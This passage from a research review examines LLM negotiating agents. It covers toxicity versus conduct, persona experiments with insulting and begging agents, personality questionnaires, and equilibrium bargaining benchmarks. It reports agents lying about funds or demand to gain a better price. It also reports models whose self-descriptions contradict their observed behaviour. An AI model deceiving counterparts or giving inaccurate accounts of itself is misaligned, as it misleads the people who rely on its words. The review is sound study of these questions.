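| Likely toxicity score | High | Low |

A toxicity classifier would flag the first message and pass the second, though a buyer would much rather get the first. Zero-shot labels might do worse, because the thanks and the apology could make the second seller look submissive. A model rater could detect the lie about the other buyer only if the researcher gave it the facts of the game, since the sentence would read the same if it were true.

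Threats need a similar check. If the second seller politely promised to walk away from anything below 95, we would need the payoffs, not a tone score, to judge whether the threat was credible. Selling at 90 earns the seller 30 and walking away earns nothing, so the threat is empty and subgame perfection rules it out. If there really were a buyer at 94, the same words would be a credible threat.

It makes sense to score tone and conduct separately. The message is enough to score tone, but scoring conduct also requires looking at the price, whether any factual claims are true, and what the sender would gain or lose by carrying out a threat. *EmoDistill* (2026), which trains negotiating agents to use emotion, draws the same distinction, since an agent that has chosen to be angry could still send a credible rejection, a sensible number or an unjustified ultimatum.

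A toxicity score can support a claim about how an agent treated its reader, for example that one agent sent more messages that people would probably find rude. A firm whose agent writes to customers has reason to care about that, regardless of the price the agent negotiates. The score can't show that an agent bargains hard, because the rude seller above gave away most of the surplus. It also can't establish intent. In an experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, GPT-4 planned an insult in its private reasoning to fit the character in its instructions. The message was still insulting to read, but the prompt is the most direct explanation for the insult.

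### Begging and insults in 2024

That experiment, from February 2024, is the best-known early test of hostile language between negotiating models. The first player was always GPT-4 without a persona. The second was also GPT-4, with either no persona, a "desperate" persona that had to beg, or a "cunning" persona whose prompt included "Humiliate your opponent as much as possible." Bianchi and colleagues ran 80 games for each pairing in each of three settings: a trade of resources, a sale, and an ultimatum game in which the players could make counteroffers over several rounds.

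In the ultimatum game, the second player without a persona almost never got more than half of the $100. The insulting player got more than half in 82% of the games that didn't end in a tie. But Bianchi and colleagues counted games without a deal as ties, so the win rate leaves them out. The average payoff includes those games at zero, and the insulting player averaged about $49, much the same as the player without a persona.

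Such an average can hide both failed negotiations and the other player's losses. In one game, an insulting player turned down an even split, demanded at least $70 and ended up with $65. If $65 were typical of its deals, an average of $49 would mean that about three games in four ended in agreement. The other player, getting $35 from each deal, would then have averaged only about $26. On those assumptions, the insulting player gained nothing from the insults and the other player lost a great deal.

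Bianchi and colleagues report that begging worked better, with feigned desperation raising payoffs by 20% against standard GPT-4. In the sale, one begging buyer said its funds were very limited and asked for a price of 45, although the rules gave buyers 100 units of money and valued the object at 60. This is the polite lie from the bicycle example, and a toxicity classifier would have found little to flag.

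The personas changed the offers as well as the words, so it's hard to attribute the result to the words. In one published example, the insulting buyer first offered 10 for an object that cost the seller 40 to make. In the ultimatum game, GPT-4's reasoning without a persona described an even split as generous and favored accepting it, while the insulting version held out for more. A polite player that also held out might have earned just as much, but Bianchi and colleagues didn't test one.

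### Anger between newer models

The 2026 experiment by Luca and colleagues is much larger. Buyer and seller agents were each assigned one of six emotional states (anger, fear, sadness, surprise, happiness or neutral) and bargained over 350 consumer products, from groceries to houses. The experiment tested all 36 pairings on five models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of these models is current, so the results extend the 2024 findings but don't establish how today's best models behave.

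Angry buyers almost never made a deal:

| Buyer's emotion | Deal rate | Discount from retail, given a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.4% | 0% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% |
| Sadness | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 8.0% |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 8.6% |
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% |

All the deal rates are low partly by design. In half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so the agents should not have reached a deal. If every deal came from the other half, the rates there would be twice as high, about 31% for neutral buyers and still under 1% for angry ones. Buyers in that half had budgets 20% above the retail price, so even the neutral agents usually failed at an easy task.

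The prompt for anger told agents how to behave. They were to "respond firmly" and resist requests for discounts, which is an odd instruction for a buyer. But when Luca and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the name of the emotion, angry buyers still closed about 0.4% of negotiations, so the word "anger" alone was enough to produce the low rate.

Luca and colleagues report that sellers cut the price about twice as fast per round for angry buyers as for neutral ones. But talks with angry buyers were much shorter, averaging 6.1 turns against 10.6. Multiplying speed by length gives a rough estimate that the total price cut was only about 16% larger for angry buyers. The reported figures also imply that Luca and colleagues divided every price cut by a single average price of about $1.5 million, so a few houses affect the speeds more than hundreds of groceries and household goods do.

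In this game the buyer decides whether to accept, so when angry buyers failed to reach a deal, they were mostly refusing it themselves. Their failures therefore don't show that anger drives a counterpart away. Some of the refusals may also have been misclassified counteroffers. The agents bargained in free text, and GPT-4o-mini classified each buyer's reply as an acceptance, a rejection or a counteroffer. If it sometimes labelled an angry counteroffer as a rejection, the negotiation ended even though the buyer had made another offer. Using the same classifier in every condition doesn't remove an error that depends on tone.

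The results for angry sellers show more about how anger affects the reader. Neutral buyers accepted 16.4% of the time when the seller was neutral and 7.6% when the seller was angry. Across all buyers, angry sellers who made a sale got an average markup over cost of 17.8%, compared with 12.8% for neutral sellers. But when failed talks are counted as zero, angry sellers' average markup was about a third lower than that of neutral sellers.

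This roughly matches the 2024 pattern of better terms in fewer deals, with no clear gain on average. The harsh, low-agreeableness persona in Keluskar and colleagues' experiment also prevented most deals, so the drop in agreement seems fairly robust across the models tested so far. But anger isn't the same as insult, and an angry seller may also ask for more. To isolate the effect of the words, a researcher could fix the seller's prices in advance and have another model write neutral, insulting and threatening versions of each offer. Any difference in how often buyers accept would then come from the language.

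## Personality questionnaires and whether they predict bargaining

A persona prompt induces a trait by telling an agent to be, for example, kind and cooperative, while a personality questionnaire measures the trait by asking the agent to rate itself. It is useful to know whether a persona prompt changes an agent's deals. A questionnaire score that predicted those deals would be more useful, because a firm could choose a negotiating agent by having the candidates fill in a short form instead of running thousands of negotiations.

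Researchers usually induce personality traits in agents with lists of adjectives. For low agreeableness, *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) uses "critical, argumentative, harsh, cold, suspicious, hostile". *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), which simulates price negotiations, randomly sets each Big Five trait to one of six levels. Kwon and colleagues gave each disputing agent fifteen adjectives, three per trait, and added "very" or "a bit" to adjust the strength.

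An observer can also rate a speaker's traits. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* prompts a model to act as a psychologist and score a speaker on the Big Five from what the speaker wrote while negotiating. If an agent's instructions call it hostile, a low agreeableness score mostly confirms that the agent followed its instructions.

### Giving the questionnaire to a model

The Big Five Inventory is a standard questionnaire of 44 short statements that begin "I see myself as someone who". The respondent rates each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A model's answers vary from run to run, so researchers repeat the questions and average the ratings. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave each model each statement 30 times and told it to return only a number.

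Every statement went into a new conversation, so the model couldn't see its earlier answers. This was a sensible precaution, since Salecha and colleagues, whom Contreras cites, found that models gave more socially desirable answers as they worked through more questions, with shifts of up to 1.2 standard deviations.

Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, and the researcher reverses those scores by subtracting them from 6. Suppose a model gives 4 to "likes to cooperate with others" and 2 to "starts quarrels with others". The 2 becomes 4, so the model's average agreeableness on these two items is 4. If it had given 4 to both, the reversed score would be 2 and the average 3. That looks like moderate agreeableness, but the model may give high scores to any statement, regardless of its content.

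### Reliability

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results. The usual statistic for consistency among the items is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items,

α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

Here is a small invented example, in which a model answers three agreeableness items under four personas:

| Persona | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
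|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The item variances are 2.5, 1.5 and 1.5, which add up to 5.5. The variance of the totals is 14.5, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 5.5/14.5), or about 0.93. Alpha is high because a persona that scores high on one item tends to score high on the others, which spreads out the totals. If the items were unrelated, the variance of the totals would be about 5.5 and alpha would be about zero.

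Alpha depends on what varies between the rows of the table. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, calculated it for eleven models in two ways. When the rows were 30 different personas, mean alphas across the models ranged from 0.79 to 0.86 depending on the trait, much like the human values of 0.79 to 0.88. When the rows differed only in sampling settings and the wording of a general system prompt, mean alphas ranged from 0.24 for extraversion to 0.72 for neuroticism. GPT-4o mini pulled these latter averages down because it gave nearly the same answers every time, leaving almost no variation from which to calculate alpha.

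The high alpha values under personas may reflect only learned associations between descriptions. A model trained on a lot of English text associates "shy" with "quiet" and "reserved", so it can answer the extraversion items consistently when given a shy persona. The agent could still bargain exactly as it did without the persona.

(Kocielnik and colleagues say they reversed 19 of the 44 items, whereas Contreras counts 16 reversed items in the same inventory. If three items were reversed by mistake, that should have lowered the alphas, so it wouldn't explain the high ones.)

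### The same score from a person and a model

Comparing a model's score with a person's requires measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same level of a trait give the same answers whichever group they belong to. Without it, an agreeableness score of 4.5 could mean different things for a person and a model.

Invariance has failed in several tests. Contreras cites Dorner and colleagues, who found that models agreed both with statements and with their opposites, by up to 1.5 points on the scale. The models' answers also did not group into the five traits as people's do, even where alpha was acceptable. The habit of agreeing can also greatly lower alpha. In Contreras's own data on 25 models, the extraversion scale had an alpha of only 0.167, compared with 0.932 when the reversed items were left out.

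Training may also push the scores in a flattering direction. Cadei and Internò (2025), in *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, collected published personality scores for 31 models released from 2020 to 2025. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreeableness rose by about 0.058 a year and neuroticism fell by about 0.055. The scores came from several questionnaires, so some of the trend may reflect which tests researchers gave to which models. But Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, found a similar pattern when they compared six models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. The trained versions scored about half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness and about one standard deviation lower on neuroticism.

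A newer model may describe itself as more agreeable because developers have trained it to sound pleasant. A score's predictive validity is how well it predicts behaviour outside the questionnaire, such as whether the model would also accept a worse price.

### Self-reports and behaviour

Han and colleagues tested predictive validity on twelve instruction-trained models. Each model filled in the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, then did four tasks:

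- a card game in which turning over more of 32 cards risks a larger loss;
- a word-association test for social stereotypes;
- factual questions for which the model stated its confidence twice;
- moral dilemmas in which a user disagreed with the model's answer, to see whether it would switch.

None of these is a bargaining task.

About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, well above the 5% expected if the answers were unrelated to behaviour. Of those significant links, 52% ran in the direction found in people, about what chance would give. Some self-reports may therefore have been related to behaviour in ways that don't match human psychology. However, repeated runs of one model are so alike that a few links could look more certain than they are. The largest Qwen model matched the human direction 82% of the time, significantly better than chance, but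 with twelve models, one such exception could easily be luck.

The researchers also tried inducing traits with personas. An agreeable persona raised self-reported agreeableness so much that each one-standard-deviation increase in the score multiplied the odds that a run had used the persona by about 50. The same increase in how often a model gave in and switched its answers on the dilemmas multiplied those odds by 1.03, so an observer could infer almost nothing from switching about whether the model had been told to be agreeable. Across three wordings of the persona, the highest figure for switching was only about 1.4.

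In these results, personality questionnaires looked close to useless for predicting what a model does, but the comparison without personas was a hard test. Only the sampling settings and general instructions varied, so each model's self-reported traits were unlikely to change much between runs, which left little variation to predict behaviour from. The traits are also very broad, and in people, the correlation between a personality trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20, which corresponds to 4% of the variation.

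### Questions about the task itself

In their 2026 experiment, Kocielnik and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier one, tried to find out whether the choice of questionnaire explained the earlier result. They kept the same four kinds of task and compared the Big Five with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. This theory, from social psychology, predicts an action from a person's attitude to it, the social pressure they feel, the control they think they have, and their intention. Its questions refer to the specific behaviour being predicted. A Big Five item might describe the respondent as cautious, while the matching item here was "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

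Each correlation below comes from runs of the same model under different sampling settings and general instructions, and is averaged over the eleven models. The Big Five figures are for the best-performing trait.

| Task | Big Five, same conversation | Task-specific questions, same conversation | Task-specific questions, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging its own confidence | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
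| Giving in to a user's opinion | 0.07 | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk in the card game | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Big Five scores did not predict how the models bargained. Of 88 correlations, each between one trait and one behaviour in one model, three were significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance. Two of those three ran in the wrong direction.

Kocielnik and colleagues conclude from these near-zero correlations and the alphas of 0.79 to 0.86 that Big Five answers are reliable but don't predict behaviour. But the high alphas are from runs with personas, while the correlations are from runs without them, where the answers were less reliable. The conclusion probably still holds. Among the traits they tried as predictors, the lowest mean alpha without personas was 0.61, for agreeableness. Dividing a correlation of 0.07 by the square root of 0.61, the standard correction for an unreliable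 questionnaire, raises it only to about 0.09.

The success of the task-specific questions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because answering them could change how a model behaved. These questions described a policy, such as making independent judgments, and models tended to adopt whatever policy they had just evaluated. The Big Five items described no policy, so they could not have this effect. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the effect went away, and the answers no longer correlated with how often models gave in to a user's opinion. Several models almost never gave in when their answers about independence were still in the conversation, but gave in 75% to 100% of the time in a new one.

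Only two of the eleven models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-reports and behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations. Personas made the self-reports more stable across conversations but did not restore the correlation in any of the other nine models.

Oddly, self-reports were negatively correlated with behaviour on the stereotype test, at −0.59 in the same conversation and −0.66 in separate ones. Models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias made more stereotyped associations. A self-report can evidently predict behaviour consistently and still mislead anyone who takes it at face value.

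A questionnaire given in the same conversation as a negotiation would probably act as a mild persona prompt. If an agent has just written that it intends to hold out for a high price, that answer works somewhat like an instruction when the offers begin. A questionnaire meant to predict how the agent will bargain in normal use should therefore be given in a separate conversation.

### A questionnaire written for models

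Contreras considered another possible explanation for the poor predictions, that the Big Five describes how people differ and models may differ in other ways. He wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave them to 25 models from 17 developers. He derived five traits from the answers: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Each had an alpha of at least 0.93.

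To measure behaviour, he collected 2,500 replies to everyday requests, such as requests for restaurant recommendations. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same five traits, and three language models rated all of them. These exchanges again involved no bargaining.

The models' descriptions of themselves correlated only weakly with people's ratings of them, at 0.09 on average (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). The raters weren't simply guessing, because their scores correlated at 0.51 with the scores language models gave. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness, where people agreed fairly well about which models were cautious, but their ratings correlated at −0.14 with self-reported caution. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with 25 models even that could be chance. Contreras estimates that confirming it would take about 50 models.

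Deference, one of the five traits, sounds relevant to bargaining because a deferential agent might be expected to give way on price. Every model's answers scored low on it, averaging between 1.01 and 1.98 out of 5. The small differences between models correlated at −0.10 with people's ratings of deference.

The results depended heavily on how the questions were asked. Of the 300 items, 240 were direct statements such as "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question". The other 60 described a situation and asked the model which of four replies it would be most likely to give. Contreras ranked the models on each behaviour by both methods. The average correlation between the two was −0.067, so a model that ranked as cautious on the statements was no more likely than any other to rank as cautious on the scenarios. Each behaviour had only five scenarios, against twenty statements,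 and short scales are usually noisier, but two decent measures of the same behaviour should still agree more closely than this.

Contreras did not report whether his scenarios predicted behaviour better than his statements, so that can't be assumed. A bargaining scenario ("the buyer offers 70 and your limit is 60; which of these four replies would you send?") might predict more than a statement about being cooperative because it is closer to the real task. But choosing one of four replies is still easier than writing one while a counterpart is pushing for a lower price.

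His results are another reason to be careful about using language models as raters. On responsiveness, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant in a single test. If it holds up, a researcher who checked a negotiation questionnaire only against a model's ratings of the transcripts might find agreement that human raters would not confirm.

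### Bargaining may be different

None of the three experiments included bargaining, so their results don't settle whether a questionnaire could predict it. Kocielnik and colleagues found large differences between tasks and warn against generalising beyond the kinds of task they tested. Questionnaires might predict bargaining better or worse than they predicted behaviour in these experiments, and there are arguments for both.

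Personas affect bargaining much more than they affected the tasks used by Han and colleagues. In the haggling experiment by Keluskar and colleagues, the disagreeable persona that prevented nearly all deals also changed how agents made offers. Grok-3 never made a deal under any persona, but it moved from its opening offer in only 56% of runs when it was disagreeable, down from 94%. Claude moved in 36% of runs with the same persona but in none when told never to accept an offer, so for Claude too the persona had a different effect from a ban on accepting.

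The contrast with the moral dilemmas makes sense because a cold, selfish persona has an obvious bearing on how to bargain over a price, while a model can adopt a warm persona without changing its answer to a dilemma. So the claim that personas change only what models say about themselves is too strong, at least for bargaining. But this evidence is about induced traits, and it doesn't show that agents without a persona differ in self-reported agreeableness and bargain accordingly.

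Results from people suggest that even a good questionnaire might not predict much. In the human disputes that Kwon and colleagues analysed, no Big Five trait significantly predicted who walked away or the final scores. More neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, with the odds falling by about a quarter for each unit on the scale. None of the three models reproduced that pattern when role-playing the personalities. Claude's willingness to accept depended on extraversion, while no trait predicted acceptance for GPT-4o mini or Gemini.

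One reason for pessimism is that a negotiation resembles the task in which a user disagrees with the model. In both, another party pushes back and the model has to decide whether to give way. In the disagreement task, self-reports from a separate conversation predicted nothing. The reason seems to be that the model's tendency to give in changed with what was in the conversation, which no questionnaire could predict. How often a model gave in with its questionnaire answers in view was unrelated to how often it gave in without them.

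A researcher could easily test whether questions about specific moves predict bargaining better than the Big Five do. The questions might ask, for example, whether the agent intends to lower its price after a first refusal. The researcher would put them to a few dozen models in separate conversations, then have each model bargain many times against the same fixed counterpart. If stated intentions predicted the size of the concessions and the Big Five did not, the task-specific questions would be more useful to a principal. If neither did, a principal would still have to watch the agent bargain to learn how much it concedes.

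Kocielnik and colleagues report that differences between models in self-reports do correlate with differences in behaviour, and suggest that the scores could help users choose a model. Contreras also compared models, but found almost no correlation. The two studies used different questions and tasks, and it is unclear which result would carry over to bargaining.

### When a situation looks like a personality

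People make a related mistake about each other. In several experiments, Morris, Larrick and Su (1999), in *Misperceiving negotiation counterparts*, found that negotiators' behaviour depended mostly on their situation, but their counterparts attributed it mainly to personality, such as how agreeable or cooperative they were. One reason is that negotiators usually don't know enough about the other side's situation to see how much it affects their behaviour.

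The bicycle seller from the earlier example should turn down 90 if another buyer has offered 94 and accept it otherwise. Someone who reads only the messages might call the seller stubborn in the first case and easy-going in the second, although the only difference is the other buyer's offer.

Morris and colleagues also point out that mistaken judgments about a counterpart's personality can be self-confirming. A buyer who decides that the seller is hostile may become curt or issue an ultimatum, and the seller may then respond in a way that seems to prove the buyer right.

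Testers can also mistake the effect of an AI agent's situation for its personality. In the dispute simulations by Kwon and colleagues, both sides ran on the same model with personalities drawn from the same pool, so any average difference between buyers and sellers had to come from the situation. Sellers scored about 34 points higher than buyers with GPT-4o mini, while buyers scored about 24 points higher than sellers with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A tester who had seen GPT-4o mini in only one role might have called it a tough negotiator if it was selling or a pushover if it was buying.

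To separate an agent's bargaining style from its circumstances, researchers can test the same agent in different situations. An agent that concedes slowly as both buyer and seller, with good alternatives and with bad ones, can reasonably be said to have a bargaining style. Such styles may be easier to detect from offers than from a questionnaire, for instance when agents face a simulated counterpart whose motives the researcher knows. Researchers can run the same check on a language model that rates personality from transcripts by having it score the messages with and without information about each side's reservation value and alternatives. If the agreeableness scores change a lot, the model was probably mistaking a strong bargaining position for a disagreeable character.

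## Comparing negotiated prices with equilibrium predictions

In the ultimatum game, backward reasoning predicts that the player who makes the only offer will keep nearly everything. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein extended this reasoning to two parties who take turns making offers, with no limit on rounds, and lose something with each delay. His model predicts a single price, which researchers can compare with the price two AI agents reach.

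### The alternating-offers formula

Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing a surplus of 1. Ann makes the first offer. If Ben rejects it, he makes an offer in the next round, and they keep alternating with no limit on the number of rounds. Ann's discount factor, *d1*, is the fraction of a gain's value that remains for her if it comes one round later. Ben's is *d2*.

The game has no last round, so we can't solve it by working backward from the end. But the rest of the game is the same each time Ann makes an offer, so she should always propose to keep the same share *x*. For the same reason, Ben should always propose to keep the same share *y* when he makes an offer.

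1. If Ben rejects Ann's offer, he gets *y* a round later, which is worth *d2* × *y* to him now. Ann offers him exactly that much and keeps *x* = 1 − *d2* × *y*.
2. By the same reasoning, Ben keeps *y* = 1 − *d1* × *x* when he makes the offer.
3. Putting the second equation into the first gives *x* = 1 − *d2* + *d1* × *d2* × *x*, so *x* = (1 − *d2*)/(1 − *d1* × *d2*).

Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and in it Ben accepts the first offer.

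If both factors are 0.9, Ann keeps 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If Ben's factor is 0.8, she keeps 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71. For the bicycle with limits of 60 and 100, a seller who makes the first offer would get about 81 from the patient buyer and about 89 from the impatient one.

Nobody waits in equilibrium, but a more patient player still gets a better price, because the price depends on how much each side would lose by waiting. If Ben's discount factor is 0.8, rejecting an offer loses him a fifth of whatever he gets next, so he will accept less from Ann than he would if he were more patient. When Ann's factor is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.9, going first doesn't make up for her being less patient, and she keeps only about 0.36.

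Most experiments limit the number of rounds, which can change the prediction a lot. If both discount factors are 0.9 and there are ten rounds, Ben makes the last offer. Working backward from that offer gives Ann a predicted share of about 0.34, compared with 0.53 without a limit.

### A formula fitted to the prices

*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of negotiated prices with Rubinstein's equilibrium. Two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which newer models have long since replaced, haggled over one item. The paper reports that the final price matched the equilibrium when both agents knew the seller's cost and the buyer's value.

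The match was much looser than that sounds, because Deng and colleagues never gave the agents discount factors. They told both agents either to be patient or that they were busy and wanted to close quickly, even at a slightly worse price. They then kept the seller's cost at 1,000 and raised the buyer's value from 1,000 to 2,900. Under the formula, the seller's share of the surplus should not change with the size of the surplus if patience stays the same. For buyer values of 2,000 and above, the share was roughly constant, at about 78% for busy agents and 63% for patient ones. From those shares, they calculated discount factors of 0.28 and 0.59.

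When both sides have the same discount factor *d*, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + *d*), which ranges from 50% to 100%, so some value of *d* would have fitted any seller's share in that range. The difference between busy and patient agents goes in the predicted direction, since the advantage of going first should shrink as both sides become more patient. But a busy buyer has been told to settle for a worse price, and the seller names the first price, so the buyer could give the seller a large share without reasoning about future rounds.

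Pairing patient agents with busy ones could have provided a real test of the two fitted factors. If the factors describe the agents, a patient seller should get about 86% from a busy buyer, and a busy seller about 49% from a patient buyer. But Deng and colleagues only paired agents with the same level of patience. They describe the comparison as qualitative and the study as a proof of concept, which seems right.

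In another part of the study, neither agent knew the other's limit, and prices differed from the midpoint between cost and value by about 8.7% of the gap between the two, on average. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that two equally weak bargainers could also end up near the middle.

### Splitting the difference

Suppose two agents simply have a habit of splitting the surplus in half. With discount factors of 0.9, they will settle at 50%, while the formula predicts 53% for the first proposer. Individual deals between AI agents vary so much that it could take more than a thousand negotiations to tell these apart reliably. Changing the game is much more efficient:

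| Game | First proposer's share, by backward reasoning | With a halving habit |
|---|---|---|
| Both factors 0.9 | 53% | 50% |
| Second mover's factor cut to 0.8 | 71% | 50% |
| First mover's factor cut to 0.8 | 36% | 50% |
| Both factors cut to 0.5 | 67% | 50% |
| Both factors 0.9, ten rounds at most | 34% | 50% |

An outside offer also helps show whether an agent is reasoning backward. Suppose the second mover can leave at any time and get 30% elsewhere. Backward reasoning still gives the first proposer 53%, because the second mover gets 47% from the deal and has no reason to leave for 30%. An agent that evenly splits the 70% a deal adds to the outside offer would give the second mover 65%.

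Deng and colleagues mainly varied the size of the surplus, which does not help distinguish the formula from the habit because both predict a constant share.

### A contract with hidden demand

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu vary each side's patience separately and state the discount factors in the prompt. A buyer and a seller negotiate an order quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the seller 30 to make, and the buyer resells it for 60. Demand averages either 80 units or 40. Only the buyer knows which, and the seller considers the two equally likely. The best order is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low, which creates a surplus of about 2,161 and 961 respectively.

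A buyer with high demand may want to pretend that demand is low. This doesn't help if the buyer gets half the surplus, because it gains about 1,080 by honestly ordering 80 units but only about 720 by ordering 40 on the terms meant for a low-demand buyer. But if the buyer is impatient and gets only a tenth of the surplus, it gains about 335 by pretending and only about 216 by being honest.

The benchmark therefore has to include the seller's beliefs as well as each side's actions. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each side's plan is a best response given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the other side's plan by the rules of probability. A seller can't treat an order of 40 as proof of low demand if high-demand buyers would place the same order. In the benchmark, low-demand buyers order slightly less than 40 units, which makes pretending to have low demand less attractive to high-demand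 buyers. Buyers who make the first offer settle in round one. When the seller goes first, high-demand buyers accept in round one, and low-demand buyers make a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. Negotiations last 1.25 rounds on average.

Liang and Xu ran 2,160 negotiations in which nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained against itself. (Their other experiments bring the total to 9,840.) They told the agents the payoff formulas, the demand figures, both discount factors and the ten-round limit, but not the equilibrium strategy.

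| | Deal rate | Rounds | Surplus achieved | Surplus after delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Flagship models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Older, cheaper models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Equilibrium benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

The flagship models (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max) chose better quantities than the older ones but took more rounds, so they were no better off once delay was counted. The average loss from delay is large partly because some agents had a discount factor of 0.4, which means each rejected offer reduced their remaining gain by 60%. But even when both agents had a discount factor of 0.9, they kept only 74.7%, against 97.5% for the benchmark.

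Sellers who went first asked for an order of 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway between the two levels of demand and far from the best order for either kind of buyer. These opening requests can't explain all of the delay, though, because negotiations took just as long when the buyer went first.

Some agents couldn't reliably calculate their own profit, so comparing their prices with an equilibrium makes little sense. Among the older models, 19.2% of deals lost money for one side, although the prompt forbade accepting such deals. The rate was 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the flagships. In one case, a low-demand buyer agreed to pay 2,400 for 40 units that would bring in about 2,161, and wrote that this left a small profit.

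### What happened when patience changed

When both factors were 0.9, buyers got 51.5% of the surplus, and the benchmark gives them 51.3%. Taken alone, this would look like a remarkable success for the theory. The other three settings tell a different story:

| Buyer's and seller's discount factors | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Buyer's actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 51.3% | 51.5% |
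| 0.7 and 0.9 | 25.0% | 51.3% |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 13.1% | 40.2% |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 91.4% | 70.9% |

In equilibrium, cutting the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 should have halved the buyer's share, but the share hardly moved. An even split of the surplus predicts this result much better than equilibrium reasoning does, but it doesn't explain the last two rows, where the less patient side clearly got less. Between those two rows, the predicted share rises by about 78 points and the actual share rose by about 31, so the agents made roughly 40% of the predicted adjustment.

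The 51.5% average doesn't describe most individual models either. With both factors at 0.9, buyers got 20.1% when GPT-4o mini played both sides and 90.4% when Qwen3-Max did. Google's three models were between 45% and 56%. The average is close to the benchmark mostly because it combines models that were far off in opposite directions.

Going first made little difference. Buyers got 54.1% when they made the first offer and 52.8% when the seller did, a gap of 1.3 points compared with about four in the benchmark. This is a little surprising, because every agent's prompt included the hint that the proposer gets the larger share. But a larger gap would have been hard to interpret, since the agents might only have been following the hint.

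Liang and Xu also ran 540 negotiations with no cost of delay. Because these had a ten-round limit, backward reasoning gives nearly all the surplus to whoever makes the last offer. Liang and Xu treat this version as having no definite prediction, which would be true if the agents could go on forever. Qwen3-Max buyers averaged 91.9% of the surplus. The seller had the last offer in half of their games, and the buyers must have averaged at least 84% in that half for the overall average to be so high, so Qwen3-Max was not working backward from round ten.

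In the equilibrium, high-demand buyers have more reason to pretend when they are impatient. Liang and Xu had another language model label the buyers' turns. It labelled 9.2% of high-demand buyers' turns as pretending when the buyer's factor was 0.4, and 17.8% when both factors were 0.9. The labels are rough, but the difference is the opposite of what the equilibrium predicts.

### The principal's patience and the agent's

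When people bargain for themselves, a single discount factor describes both how much they lose from delay and how they weigh that loss. Liang and Xu point out that the two can differ when a firm uses an agent. The firm's real patience depends on what it loses by waiting, for instance while a manager reviews an offer, whereas the agent's patience is a number that the firm can set freely in the prompt.

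The drop from 95.4% to 66.2% is evidence that the agents did poorly on the objective in their prompt, which told them to maximise their payoff after discounting. It doesn't estimate the money a real firm would lose, because a round may cost the firm almost nothing if agents exchange offers in seconds. The agents responded somewhat to discounting, taking 4.02 rounds without it and 3.39 when both discount factors were 0.9. More reasoning also helped GPT-5.2, which kept 70.7% of the surplus after delay at its low reasoning setting and 78.5% at its high one, with no significant change in how it divided the surplus.

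Liang and Xu tested whether a firm should state its true patience in the prompt. They gave one side discount factors of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 in turn, kept the other side at 0.9, and scored the results using the firm's true discount factor. When the true factor was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers with 0.9 in the prompt, but five of the nine did better as buyers with a lower number. In Rubinstein's model, understating your patience reduces your share of the surplus. Here, buyers given 0.7 got the same share on average as buyers given 0.9 and settled about 0.3 rounds sooner, which probably partly explains why some did better with a lower number.

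The best setting also depended on the true cost of delay. When the firm's true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did best as sellers if the prompt gave it as 0.9.

Both agents always saw both sides' patience numbers, so changing the buyer's number also changed what the seller knew about the buyer. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of telling an agent to be patient from the effect of convincing its counterpart that it is. In a real market, a firm writes only its own agent's prompt, and the other side has no particular reason to believe any number the agent announces, so it's unclear whether such instructions would matter there.

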